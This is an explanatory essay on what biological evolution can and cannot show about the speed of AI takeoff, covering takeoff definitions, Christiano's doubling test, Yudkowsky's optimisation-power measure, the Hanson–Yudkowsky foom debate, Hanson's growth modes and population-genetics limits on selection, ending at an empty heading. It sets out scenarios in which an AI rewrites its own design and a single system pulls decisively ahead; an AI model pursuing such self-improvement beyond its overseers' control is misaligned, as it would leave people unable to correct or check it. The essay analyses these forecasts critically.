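# What biological evolution can and cannot tell us about the speed of AI takeoff

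## Takeoff, natural selection and machine learning

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about how long it will last and how smooth it will be. They have no completed takeoff to study, so many reason from biological evolution, the process that produced human intelligence. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to build brains, and humans then used theirs to learn, teach and invent much faster than evolution proceeds. Some researchers infer from this history that AI could improve very suddenly. Others expect steadier progress from it, or think that evolution and AI development have too little in common to support either conclusion.

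### How fast, and how smooth

The best-known definition of takeoff speed, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is based on clock time. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, Bostrom asks how long it will take to get from human-level machine intelligence to radical superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The length matters to him because it limits how people could respond. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, also use clock time but with different cut-offs. They count months, weeks or days as fast, and years or decades as slow. A six-month takeoff is therefore moderate for Bostrom and fast for them.

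Both ends of the interval are hard to locate. Machines reach human level at different tasks at different times. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review by AI Impacts, a research group that studies technological trends, gives the example of driverless cars, which might be far better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe in all circumstances. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work.) A forecaster who sets a low bar for "human-level" dates the start of takeoff earlier, and so reports a longer takeoff, than a colleague who sets a higher bar, even if they agree about every event along the way.

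A discontinuity is a gain much larger than expected from the earlier trend on the same measure. AI Impacts expresses its size as the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the previous rate. On one record of computer chess ratings, the group finds a jump in 2007 equal to a little over five years of progress. It excludes first appearances, because the first scooter of a new brand would otherwise count as infinitely many years of progress in the number of such scooters. Large jumps are rare, but AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) lists ten events that each delivered more than a century of progress at the previous rate, along with 53 smaller or less certain cases.

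The speed of a takeoff doesn't determine whether it is discontinuous. *Takeoff*, a chapter of an online AI safety textbook, defines continuity by how surprising progress is, so rapid progress can be continuous if it follows a predictable curve, and slow progress can be discontinuous if it includes breakthroughs that nobody foresaw. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares rapid, continuous progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep but has no sudden jumps in height. The essay discusses a forecast by Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with no break in the curve.

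Many writers say "slow takeoff" when they mean a smooth one, which confuses smoothness with speed. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than an abrupt one, because developers would be using AI for AI research all along instead of only near the end.

### Christiano's test

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued for a slow takeoff, which he defined in terms of the world economy. Takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before the first one-year doubling begins. If the two intervals could overlap, every growing economy would meet this definition, because any four years that end with a one-year doubling contain a doubling. Even a slow takeoff would mean upheaval, since doubling output in four years takes growth of about 19% a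 year, whereas at 3% a year output doubles in about 23 years.

A comment on the LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple example in which AI can fully substitute for human labour, human output is 1, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI output reaches 1, because total output then grows from 2 to 4. Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81, so total output grew from about 1.01 to 2 over those four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output would make that a full doubling. This economy therefore meets the test for a slow takeoff, which requires a four-year doubling to finish before the first one-year doubling begins.

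The same arithmetic gives a different result if AI output grows tenfold a year. The first one-year doubling then begins when AI output is an eighth of human output, as the total goes from 1.125 to 2.25. AI had added only about 12% to the economy over the previous four years, so this counts as a fast takeoff under the test. Yet AI output followed a steady exponential trend in both cases, with no discontinuity.

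In its general form, in which an eight-year doubling must precede a two-year doubling and so on, Christiano's test is also a poor guide to clock time, because a takeoff can count as fast and still take millennia. Daniel Kokotajlo looked for fast takeoffs in historical estimates of world output by checking for doublings that occurred before output had ever doubled over a period four times as long. He found a clear case between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in a thousand years without having previously doubled in four thousand. A likely second case, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, coincides with the beginning of agriculture, though the records for that period are sparse.

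World output is also a weak measure of takeoff because it can lag behind ability. A system might become extremely capable inside a laboratory before businesses had changed much, and the test would then register the takeoff late or after it was over. A claim about takeoff therefore needs a stated measure, since "fast" on one measure does not imply "fast" or "discontinuous" on another. Agreeing on terms would only partly resolve disagreements. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) concludes that unclear definitions account for some of the disagreement among AI forecasters, but that people with similar training who look at the same data still often reach very different views.

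### Natural selection

Natural selection needs variation, inheritance and differential reproduction. In a population of mice living on dark rock, for example, coats differ in shade, partly because the mice's genes differ. Young mice inherit those genes and so tend to resemble their parents. Hawks catch more of the pale mice, so dark mice leave more young on average, and the genes for dark coats become more common in the next generation. Over many generations, as mutation supplies new variants and sexual reproduction shuffles the old ones, this process can build organs as intricate as an eye or a brain.

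Biologists call an organism's expected reproductive success its fitness. Fitness depends on the surroundings, so the advantage would reverse if the mice moved to pale sand. Natural selection favours variants that do well under present conditions, and it cannot preserve a harmful variant for its future usefulness. Mutations arise regardless of whether they would help.

An animal with a brain also learns during its life. A mouse that discovers a safe route to food changes the connections between its neurons, but not the genes it passes on. Evolution searches slowly over genomes, while each animal it produces learns much faster. The slower search that shapes a learner is called the outer loop, and the learner's own learning is called the inner loop.

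### Training a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Developers train it mainly by gradient descent. They run the network on a batch of examples, measure its error, and calculate for every parameter whether a slight increase would raise or lower that error. Then they adjust all the parameters a little in the direction that reduces it. Writing θ for the parameters, L for the error and η for the size of the step, each round is

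θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old)

where the gradient ∇L is the list of those calculated effects. Training repeats the step a great many times. A language model starts by learning to predict the next fragment of text in a huge collection of writing, and developers usually train it further on examples of good answers or with rewards for completing tasks.

Gradient descent works on a single network and computes which way to move each parameter before moving it. The gradient has no equivalent in natural selection, where variants arise in a population and some leave more descendants than others.

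When training ends, the developer normally fixes the weights, and every copy of the model uses the same ones. The model can still learn in a limited way from its context window, the text it can take into account at once. For example, if the window contains a dozen invented words with their translations, the model can often translate a sentence built from them. Its weights have not changed, so it loses the vocabulary once the word list leaves the window, unless someone supplies the list again or trains the model on it.

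Researchers also do a search outside the training of any one system, trying out network designs and training methods and keeping those that work. AI Impacts separates the computing that goes into AGI into searching for designs, training particular systems and running them, and suggests that the search takes much more computing than training, which in turn takes much more than running. If natural selection corresponds to gradient descent, then learning within the context window corresponds to an animal's learning during its life. If it corresponds to the researchers' search, a mapping that the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes prefers, then training corresponds to lifetime learning. An argument that switches mappings partway through is no longer making the same comparison.

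### The parts of an evolutionary analogy

An argument from evolution to takeoff speed has three parts: a feature of evolution, a claimed counterpart in AI, and an inference about speed. For example, skull size limits brain size. The counterpart in AI is the hardware on which a network runs, and a developer can add to it by buying more chips. The inference is that AI could grow past the human brain much faster than evolution enlarged the brains of human ancestors. Like many of these arguments, this one relies on a contrast between evolution and AI. Each part can fail separately. Something other than the skull may have limited brain size. Hardware might be a poor counterpart if money, electricity or training data limit AI in much the same way. And larger networks might bring only modest gains in ability, in which case the inference fails even though the comparison holds.

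Analogies also apply at different levels. One way to sort them is to adapt the levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 for any information-processing system.

Comparisons at the level of the outer algorithm compare one search with another. One argument, for example, is that natural selection found general intelligence through blind search, so human engineers should not find it impossibly hard to reach.

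The inner algorithm is the learner that the search produces. People compare inner algorithms when they compare brains with neural networks, for instance by ranking animals by number of neurons and asking what each increase added. A simple rule that more neurons bring more intelligence seems to fit chimpanzees, which have about 28 billion neurons, and humans, which have about 86 billion, but it doesn't fit the African elephant, which has about 250 billion.

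Comparisons at the level of effects are between results, regardless of what produced them. One example is the ape-to-human argument that the rapid rise of humans after their split from chimpanzees suggests AI could rise rapidly too.

Takeoff concerns AI's effects on the world. An analogy between searches or between learners therefore bears on takeoff speed only when combined with an explanation of how a given change in the search or the learner turns into ability in the world. Many arguments omit this explanation. Some analogies also mix the search with the learner. For example, a forecaster who adds up all the computation in evolution's history counts the computation done by nervous systems as part of the search.

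### Three uses of evolution

The wiki entry *Evolution* lists ways that writers on AI risk appeal to evolution, such as arguing that AGI is plausible at all and comparing chimpanzee and human intelligence. These two uses require different degrees of similarity between evolution and AI.

Evolution can serve as proof that something is possible. Human brains show that physical systems can have general intelligence and that a process without foresight can produce such systems. Applying this to AI requires little similarity between evolution and machine learning, only that nothing essential to intelligence is unique to living tissue, but it provides almost no evidence about speed. People often stretch it into the stronger claim that intelligence must be easy to find. Carl Shulman and Bostrom examined the objection that observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, even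 if it almost never evolves anywhere, so their existence doesn't show how much luck it took.

Forecasters also use evolution to make numerical estimates. In a draft report on when transformative AI might arrive, Ajeya Cotra estimated the computation performed over evolutionary history at about 10^41 operations. She used this figure as one of several biological anchors, which are quantities from biology used to estimate how much computation it would take to build such a system. This requires a common unit and some reason to think that an operation in a nervous system is roughly equivalent to one on a chip. Treating the figure as an upper limit also assumes that human developers search at least as efficiently as natural selection did.

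Even a correct total for the computation required would not be enough to predict how quickly AI will improve as developers approach it. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, extends the biological anchors framework to takeoff speeds. It starts from the amount of computation that would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020, which Davidson describes as highly uncertain. Its forecast of speed also depends on estimates that do not come from evolution, such as how fast developers acquire computing power and how much AI helps with its own development.

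The most ambitious use of evolution is to argue that the cause that made ability rise quickly in evolution will also operate in AI. This argument works only if we have identified the right cause in evolution, if that cause has the same relation to ability in AI, and if no factor that evolution lacked, such as the ability to copy a trained mind exactly, is large enough to swamp it. This is why disputes about human origins matter. If a single missing component held back the ancestors of humans, an AI system might leap ahead when developers supply its equivalent. AI Impacts thinks that human success may owe more to groups that share innovations than to superior individual minds. In that case, the thing to watch in AI would be how well many systems pass on what they learn.

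## Evolution and intelligence as optimisation processes

In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the search for good designs had suddenly accelerated a few times, each time because something changed how the search itself worked. He thought this cause of acceleration would carry over from evolution to AI, and he expected an AI that redesigns itself to be a change comparable only to the origin of life. His essay *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* presents natural selection and human thought as two cases of the same kind of process. The economist Robin Hanson disagreed, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts from their debate on the blog they shared. "Foom" is their word for an AI's very rapid self-improvement.

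### Small targets in large spaces

An optimisation process is any process that reliably finds rare, highly ranked outcomes in a large space of possibilities, whether or not it thinks. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10^29 atoms. Almost no arrangement of those atoms is a vehicle, and shuffling just the parts of the air conditioner would almost always break it. Better cars than the Corolla are possible, but its designers still had to find an arrangement within a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

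The same description fits planning, where the space contains possible futures instead of possible designs. In chess, for example, few of the many legal moves lead to a win. The description also fits natural selection, which has no plan but in effect ranks organisms by how well they reproduce. Yudkowsky treats the description as an approximation in both cases. In some populations, for instance, variant A displaces B, B displaces C and C displaces A, and he doesn't count this cycle as optimisation.

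Describing something as an optimisation process is useful when it is easier to predict where it will end up than how it will get there. Someone playing against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could predict that it would win without being able to predict its moves. Describing a coin that always lands heads this way adds nothing, because "it always lands heads" is already a complete description.

### Optimisation power in bits

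In two further posts of 2008, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky suggested a way to measure how small a target a process has hit. Rank all the possibilities, count those at least as good as the one reached, and divide by the total. The negative base-2 logarithm of that share is the optimisation power in bits:

optimisation power = −log₂ (possibilities ranked at least as high as the outcome ÷ all possibilities)

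Suppose a machine has ten on-off switches, which give 1,024 possible settings, and one setting makes it run best. An engineer who finds that setting has hit a target of 1 in 1,024, which is 10 bits. An engineer who finds only the 32nd-best setting has hit a target of 32 in 1,024, or 1 in 32, which is 5 bits. Each extra bit halves the target, so 20 bits is a target of about one in a million.

This number doesn't account for the resources used in the search. An engineer who tries all 1,024 settings and one who works out the answer after 20 trials both score 10 bits, although the second did something much more impressive. As one reader pointed out, a measure that leaves out resources will usually favour exhaustive search. Yudkowsky therefore proposed to measure intelligence by dividing optimisation power by the resources used. That gives the first engineer about 0.01 bits per trial and the second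 0.5. He also calls evolution stupid by human standards, even though nobody can yet build a butterfly, because evolution has used vastly more time and material than human engineers have. He adds that intelligence must work across many domains, which excludes a system that can only play chess.

The result depends on which resource we divide by, since a process can use few trials but a lot of energy. It also depends on which possibilities are counted. Suppose the machine has ten more switches and won't run unless they are all off. There are now 1,048,576 settings, and the best one scores 20 bits. An engineer who assumes the extra switches stay off would still count 10 bits for the same running machine.

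Possibilities also cannot always simply be counted. *How to measure optimisation power* objects that Yudkowsky's definition doesn't make clear what a million random tries would be. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* adds a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. The score then depends on the default, and there is no obvious default for something like the history of life.

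The ranking raises a similar problem, since the best coat for a mouse depends on the colour of the ground. Hanson commented that without limits on what a process might prefer, we could explain any behaviour as the optimisation of something. After 30 coin tosses, for example, we could always claim that some mind wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky answered that a supposed preference has to improve predictions made in advance. Even then, a high score isn't always evidence of an optimiser. Another reader imagined a case in which any optimiser present would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result would then be evidence that none was present, even though chance produces a result that good only once in 1,024 tries.

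For takeoff, the main limitation is that bits describe a result, not how hard or slow it was to reach. A searcher that only moves uphill will find the top of a single smooth hill but may get stuck on a minor peak in a mountain range, even if the highest point is equally rare on both maps. Yudkowsky agreed that a problem can be easy for one searcher and very hard for another, and that we can't calculate exact scores for most real problems. To forecast speed, we would need to know how many bits each new AI system could add and what resources that would take, which the measure cannot provide.

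### From replicators to science

Yudkowsky describes the history of life as a series of changes in search. He calls the designs that a process produces, such as cats and butterflies, the object level, and the process itself the meta level. Most change happens at the object level.

Before life there was no cumulative search. Some stars burned longer than others, but they didn't pass on whatever made them last. Without a process that builds on earlier successes, finding something with 40 bits of optimisation would take about a trillion samples.

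The first replicator, perhaps a short strand of RNA, made copies of itself. Copying made its pattern more common, but Yudkowsky puts more weight on the copying errors. Some errors produced better replicators, which made more copies with errors of their own, so evolution's search could start from its latest success each time. He thinks the amount of living matter was much less important. Replacing several tons of primitive replicators with a few dozen modern cells would have reduced the mass of life but advanced the search by billions of years.

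Cells tied together the fates of the genes inside them, so a gene that made a useful chemical kept the benefit. DNA separated information storage from the cell's chemical work and allowed the information to be copied more accurately. Yudkowsky was unsure whether to count these as changes to the search itself or as discoveries that opened up better designs.

Sex is Yudkowsky's clearest example of a change to how evolution searches. Evolution had been a cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection, and sex added mating and the recombination of genes. Useful mutations that arose in different families could now end up in one descendant. But this long-run speed-up can't explain why sex evolved, since selection favours only what helps within a few generations. He thinks this is one reason improvements to evolution itself have been so rare.

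Brains also search for solutions, but for most of their history they added little to what evolution was doing, because they lacked its range and its ability to accumulate results. A cat learns during its life, but nearly all of that learning is lost when it dies. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither worked out how to do so from scratch, and neither can build what the other builds.

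Human brains acquired the ability to make a huge variety of things and to pass on skills through language and writing. A programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, whereas natural selection needs millions of years to produce a complex new design. Science then further improved the search for new designs by giving people better methods for finding things out.

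Even so, the brain's scientific discoveries left its own basic design unchanged, so Yudkowsky calls it a protected level. Natural selection was almost as well protected, because the organisms it produced had changed little about how it works. Yudkowsky compares both to a traveller who jumps from island to island and often finds better islands close to good ones. The traveller can progress faster and faster without getting stronger legs.

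He says the speed of a search depends on the quality of the options nearby, the resources available and how efficiently the search uses them. A mutation that lets more animals live on the same food increases the resources, because more mutations arise in a larger population, but it doesn't change how selection works. Farming did something similar for human thought by supporting many more people, some of whom could specialise.

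### Closing the loop

In "Recursive Self-Improvement", a post from the debate, Yudkowsky sorts the work behind any solved problem into five layers. He admits the boundaries are partly arbitrary.

| Layer | What it contains | Human example |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive | The process that builds the mind | Natural selection |
| Cognitive | The mind's basic algorithms | Brain circuitry |
| Metaknowledge | Knowledge of how to find things out | Scientific method |
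| Knowledge | Facts and theories | How gravity works |
| Object | The particular problem | Designing a bridge |

In humans, each layer in the table mostly influences the layers below it. Evolution produced the brain, brains invented science, science led to a theory of gravity, and engineers used that theory to design a bridge. Building the bridge doesn't change the brain's design. New knowledge can lead to better methods, but the top two layers have hardly changed during recorded history.

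An AI system starts out in a similar position, with human programmers in the top layer. If someone asks it to write a chess program, it uses its knowledge and algorithms to produce one. But if someone asks it for a better way to store and retrieve memories, and its own memory uses the old method, it can install the new one in itself and approach its next problem with a better memory. The bottom layer has then become the top one, since the AI's work on a particular problem is also part of the process that builds its mind.

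Many people told Yudkowsky that humanity has been improving itself in this way for a long time. He replied that using agriculture to support more inventors differs from rewriting the algorithms that do the inventing. He thinks we tend to underrate those algorithms because we can't observe them in ourselves. A chimpanzee can't become a scientist by being told to test its ideas, because its brain circuitry is different from ours.

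Yudkowsky accepted that some closed loops don't lead to rapid growth. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can speed itself up only once. EURISKO, an early AI program that could modify its own rules of thumb, made a few useful changes and then stopped improving. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron leads to 0.9994 more on average and grows without limit if each leads to 1.0006. He expected an AI either to stall or to take off within weeks or hours, and thought a gradual takeoff would require a very narrow range of conditions. As evidence, he cited the evolution of human ancestors, in which improvements to the brain did not seem to become ever harder to find.

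This is the weakest step in his argument. A chain reaction grows steadily only while each round multiplies the last by the same factor, but an AI might find large improvements at first and much smaller ones later, so its progress would slow. How quickly the returns diminish is a question about AI research, and natural selection reached human brains by a very different route. Yudkowsky himself made the returns on reinvesting intelligence the central question of *Intelligence explosion microeconomics* (2013), and noted that researchers had made very little attempt to treat it formally.

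The loop can also be slow to complete. Yudkowsky was thinking of a program that edits its own source code, but a modern neural network's abilities depend mostly on its trained weights. An AI that finds a better network design may have to wait for a long and expensive training run before any system benefits.

### Predicting across a change in causes

Yudkowsky argues against extrapolation by imagining a spirit that has watched the universe since the Big Bang. It has seen stars and planets form, but never anything that copies itself. When the first replicator appears, the spirit might expect it to fill its tidal pool and stop there. A prediction of squirrels would sound insane, because no earlier trend pointed to anything like them. Yudkowsky doubts he would have done better. To foresee what was coming, the spirit would need to reason about causes and notice that copying with errors amounts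 to a search.

He draws the general rule that a trend is a poor guide once the process behind it changes. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, depended on human engineers thinking at human speed. He was willing to extrapolate it for a few more years, but not to a world where minds a million times faster designed the chips. He would expect faster progress there, but did not claim to know how much faster or whether the curve would still be exponential.

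The rule is sound, but it supports less than the story suggests. For billions of years, a spirit that expected the next million years to resemble the last would nearly always have been right. Yudkowsky used hindsight to pick the rare moment when that expectation failed. Someone in the present has to decide whether a new development is a real change in causes or one more invention within the old process. The failure of old trends also doesn't make any particular alternative likely. Yudkowsky accepted part of this when he limited himself to rough qualitative conclusions on questions where the reasons seemed heavily one-sided.

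### Hanson's objections

Hanson rejected the contrast between superficial analogies and deep causes. He argued that every comparison ignores some details, and that which ones it can safely ignore depends on the question. You need a hammer's length and the mass of its head to work out how hard it hits, but its colour and texture to decide whether to hang it on a wall. AI, farming and industry differ in many ways, but they may still be alike in the ways that matter for growth.

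Hanson preferred concepts from research on economic growth because thousands of researchers had tried them on many cases over several decades. Yudkowsky had developed his own concepts, which few others had used. Yudkowsky replied that grouping AI with farming and industry as "sudden growth speedups" assumes much of what Hanson needed to show.

In June 2008, months before this exchange, Hanson tried to test the optimisation story against history. He took it to imply that natural selection and human culture brought the largest increases in growth, followed by cells, sex, writing and science. He compared this with a list of major events in the fossil record: the first cells (3.8 billion years ago), filamentous bacteria (3.5 billion), complex single-celled organisms (1.8 billion), sexual reproduction among them (1.1 billion) and animals (0.6 billion). At most two of these five events changed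 the search in the way Yudkowsky had in mind.

Hanson thought the human record looked no better. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to help grow crops. He thought it more likely that people had slowly learned enough about plants and animals to settle in one place. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without much effect. He guessed that the key step towards industry was the formation of networks of specialists, which needed a large and dense economy.

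Yudkowsky denied that his view implied these predictions. He said that changes to the search are rare, and that an ordinary invention can have enormous effects if it opens up many others. He also questioned whether growth is a good measure of search. For example, a new kind of wolf that hunts 20% better but uses 10% more energy could replace the old kind. Because the supply of prey is limited, the total number of wolves could fall even though evolution had produced a better hunter.

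The wolf example is a good reason to be cautious about using population or output to measure design. But if, on this defence, changes to the search need not show up as accelerations in the historical record, that record can't provide much evidence that the next such change will cause one. Hanson made this point and asked what other data Yudkowsky had to connect his concepts to.

They also disagreed about where an acceleration would happen. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to pull far ahead of everything else, while Hanson expected the gains to spread across the whole economy. Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 it gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had foreseen much of modern computing, yet his team never became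 extraordinarily productive, and he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community. Yudkowsky was astonished that anyone would compare a mouse with a self-improving AI.

Hanson accepted that some earlier transitions had produced overwhelming winners, as when life left non-living matter far behind and humans did the same to other animals. He attributed these leads to the difficulty of passing innovations across such boundaries. A chimpanzee can't copy human language, for example. Farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads because their neighbours could learn from them. By this reasoning, the outcome for AI depends heavily on how easily rival developers can copy one another.

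Hanson thought there was less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and judged that Yudkowsky put the chance above 10%. Hanson expected software copies of scanned human brains to arrive first. Neither based his forecast on large trained neural networks, which have since become the leading approach to AI.

### Growth in three modes

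Hanson's own forecast came from a statistical model of economic history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he assembled 54 estimates of world output covering two million years. According to Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, he was the first to study economic output, rather than population, over such a long span.

No one recorded output for most of that time. The economic historian Brad De Long had inferred it from population, reasoning that most people lived close to subsistence. Hanson used De Long's figures, with newer population estimates for the period before 10,000 BC. He fitted three periods of exponential growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry. For comparison, he added the earlier growth in the size of the largest animal brains. The table gives his preferred version as revised in May 2000, with the speed-ups worked out from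 the doubling times.

| Mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Speed-up over previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 145 times |

The model also estimates that farming replaced hunting fairly sharply, perhaps because they competed for land and labour, while industry has taken over from farming much more gradually. This slower transition is why industry became dominant so late and why output was still doubling only about every 15 years when Hanson wrote.

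If the next mode speeds up growth by one of the same three factors, world output will double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. Each earlier economic mode lasted for about eight or nine doublings. If industry had lasted for as many, its successor would have started in 1976 or 1996. No new mode had started by either date, so Hanson said only that the change might come within the next century. In the debate he added that the transition would take a few years at most.

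Hanson predicted one doubling every two weeks. At that rate, output would grow about 67-million-fold in a year, and a growth mode that lasted for nine doublings would end in about four months. He therefore expected a sudden and enormous acceleration, as Yudkowsky did, and they differed mainly over its cause and whether it would begin inside one project.

The close agreement between 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks makes the estimate look more precise than it is. The estimate uses three speed-ups, one of which compares the growth of animal brains with the growth of an economy. Hanson also tried a model that adds four exponential curves, and it fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% rather than 1.7%. It gives possible doubling times from about 18 days to four years, and starting dates of 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162. In another version of the abstract, Hanson wrote that the data only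 "weakly" suggest a new mode, with a doubling time of days.

*A note on historical economic growth* points out that growth may have accelerated continuously rather than moving through separate modes. Hanson tested one simple curve of continuous acceleration and found that it fitted much worse, with an average error of 10%, and that it predicted infinite output in 2004. This counts against that curve, but it doesn't rule out every form of continuous acceleration.

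### Checking the predictions

In Hanson's preferred model, industry draws level with the older part of the economy in 2020, when total growth is the average of the two modes' rates. That average is nearly 6% a year, or a doubling about every 12 or 13 years. World output has grown by only roughly 3% to 4% a year since 2000, which means a doubling about every 18 to 23 years. The industrial mode has therefore not sped up as the model implied, which is a reason to be cautious about using that mode's 6.3-year doubling time to predict the next one.

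The larger prediction, of a new mode that doubles output within weeks, could still come true. But Hanson gave a 25–50% chance that the series would not continue roughly as before. He said that its failure would surprise him by only one or two bits, so it would be weak evidence against his general approach.

Yudkowsky made fewer numerical predictions. He guessed that the speed of natural selection rises with the logarithm of population size, up to some maximum, and suggested that biologists could test this in the laboratory. He also expected sex to increase both the rate at which new adaptations replace old ones and the amount of genetic information a species can maintain. Experiments could support these predictions without showing that AI will behave the same way.

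His claim that self-improvement will either stall or explode applies directly to AI. If AI systems did a growing share of AI research for several years and progress neither stalled nor exploded, that would be evidence against the claim. A defender could answer that AI isn't fully improving itself while people still do any essential part of the work. The claim is testable only if its supporters say in advance how much of the research AI must be doing before they expect an explosion.

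The two forecasts conflict most clearly on how far the leading AI project could get ahead of its competitors. Hanson doubted that the first project to copy a human brain in software could be much more than a year ahead, because so much money would be invested and information leaks so readily. Yudkowsky's scenario requires one system to gain decades' worth of technology in a short time. Evidence would support Hanson's forecast if the lead stayed small as AI took over more of its own development, and Yudkowsky's if the lead widened rapidly.

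## How fast natural selection works and how much search it needed

Many arguments for a rapid takeoff assume, as Yudkowsky does, that evolution is stupid by human standards. On this view, if such a slow, weak search produced human intelligence, a better one should produce it much sooner. Evolution did take a long time, but partly because animals take time to grow up. At 25 years per human generation, 10,000 generations take 250,000 years, however much selection achieves in each one. To judge how weak the search was, we need to know what selection can do in one generation and how much computation the whole search would take.

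### Fisher's theorem

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published his fundamental theorem of natural selection, which relates the speed of adaptation to differences in fitness within a population. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, proves a simple version before modelling AI systems that design their successors. Suppose that each genetic type has a fixed fitness and that offspring are exact copies of their parents. Then

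rise in mean fitness per generation = variance of fitness ÷ mean fitness

If half the population has a fitness of 1.0 and the other half 1.1, the mean is 1.05. Each half is 0.05 away from the mean, so the variance is 0.05², or 0.0025. Dividing the variance by the mean gives the rise in mean fitness, about 0.0024, so the next generation's mean is about 1.0524. The fitter type takes 48 generations to go from half the population to 99% of it. By then the population has almost no variance left, so mean fitness almost stops rising until mutation supplies new variation.

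Selection is much faster when fitness varies more. If the two halves had fitnesses of 0.5 and 1.5, mean fitness would rise by 25% in one generation. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that evolution is slow in general. But *The "New Synthesis"*, a paper on evolutionary genetics, points out that an organism's reproductive capacity limits how much fitness can vary. Elephants have few calves, so their fitness can vary less than that of cod, which lay millions of eggs, although chance kills most young cod whatever their genes.

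Mutation removes the guarantee that mean fitness will rise, because most mutations that affect fitness reduce it. The change in mean fitness is the gain from selection plus the average effect of mutation, and these can cancel out. If the fittest design works only when nearly every detail is right, most of its descendants will have mutations that make them work poorly, and a less fit design that tolerates errors can displace it. Harris notes that experiments on virus evolution have confirmed this prediction.

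### Information gained per generation

Selection also has a limit in bits, the unit Yudkowsky used for optimisation power. His essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of two parents with 16 children, of whom only two can survive and reproduce if the population is to stay the same size. Cutting 16 possibilities to 2 provides 3 bits of selection. If half the children die, selection provides 1 bit. Yudkowsky took this number of bits per generation as evolution's speed limit, shared among all the genes. Some of the selection must also remove harmful mutations from genes that already work.

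At 1 bit per generation, the human line could have gained only about 240,000 bits, or 30 kilobytes, in the six million years since it split from chimpanzees. At 100 bits per generation, it could have gained 3 megabytes.

The physicist David MacKay showed that sex could make such a difference. In his 2003 textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, he modeled a genome of G on-off sites, with fitness equal to the number of sites in the right state. Each generation the population doubles, and only the fitter half survives. With mutation alone, the population gains at most about 1 bit per generation, but if parents also mix their genes, it can gain on the order of √G bits, or roughly 100 bits for 10,000 sites.

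Suppose two parents each have the right setting at 6,000 of the 10,000 sites, but not the same 6,000. They differ at about 4,800 sites, and at each of these a child has an even chance of inheriting the right setting. Their children also have 6,000 sites right on average, but with a standard deviation of about 35, so the better half of the children average about 28 more than their parents. Without sex, the population has to wait for new mutations, and most of those do harm in a genome that is already 60% right.

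This doesn't conflict with the fact that the death of half the offspring supplies only 1 bit, because that figure is for one draw from the population. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a more general bound for the whole population. They measure information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of different evolutionary outcomes away from what chance alone would produce. If selection completely determines n letters of DNA, it has accumulated 2n bits, because each letter has four possibilities. The bound is

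information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

where N is the population size and C measures variation in fitness. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. If exactly half the population reproduces, C is 1 bit, so the ceiling for a sexual population of 1,000 is 2,000 bits per generation.

Real populations usually stay well below this ceiling, especially under strong selection. Suppose one member of a population of 100 carries a new gene variant. By chance alone, its descendants have a 1% probability of taking over. Letting only that individual reproduce makes this certain, a gain of 6.6 bits. But C is then also 6.6, so the population gains 1 bit per unit of C. Very weak selection can gain up to 100 bits per unit. Hledík and colleagues say that earlier researchers, including the geneticist Motoo Kimura, derived much stricter limits because their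 models left out chance.

Selection is most efficient when it slightly favours many variants at once. In one simulation by Hledík and colleagues, with 40 individuals and 1,000 sites, weak selection maintained 88 bits of information even though fitness hardly varied within the population.

MacKay's √G rate is much too high for real organisms, though how much too high is uncertain. He derived it for an unusually favourable case, in which each site contributes to fitness independently. The effect of a real gene often depends on other genes, so mixing two good genomes can break up combinations that worked. Even so, one bit per generation is too low to be a general speed limit.

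### Selection compared with gradient descent

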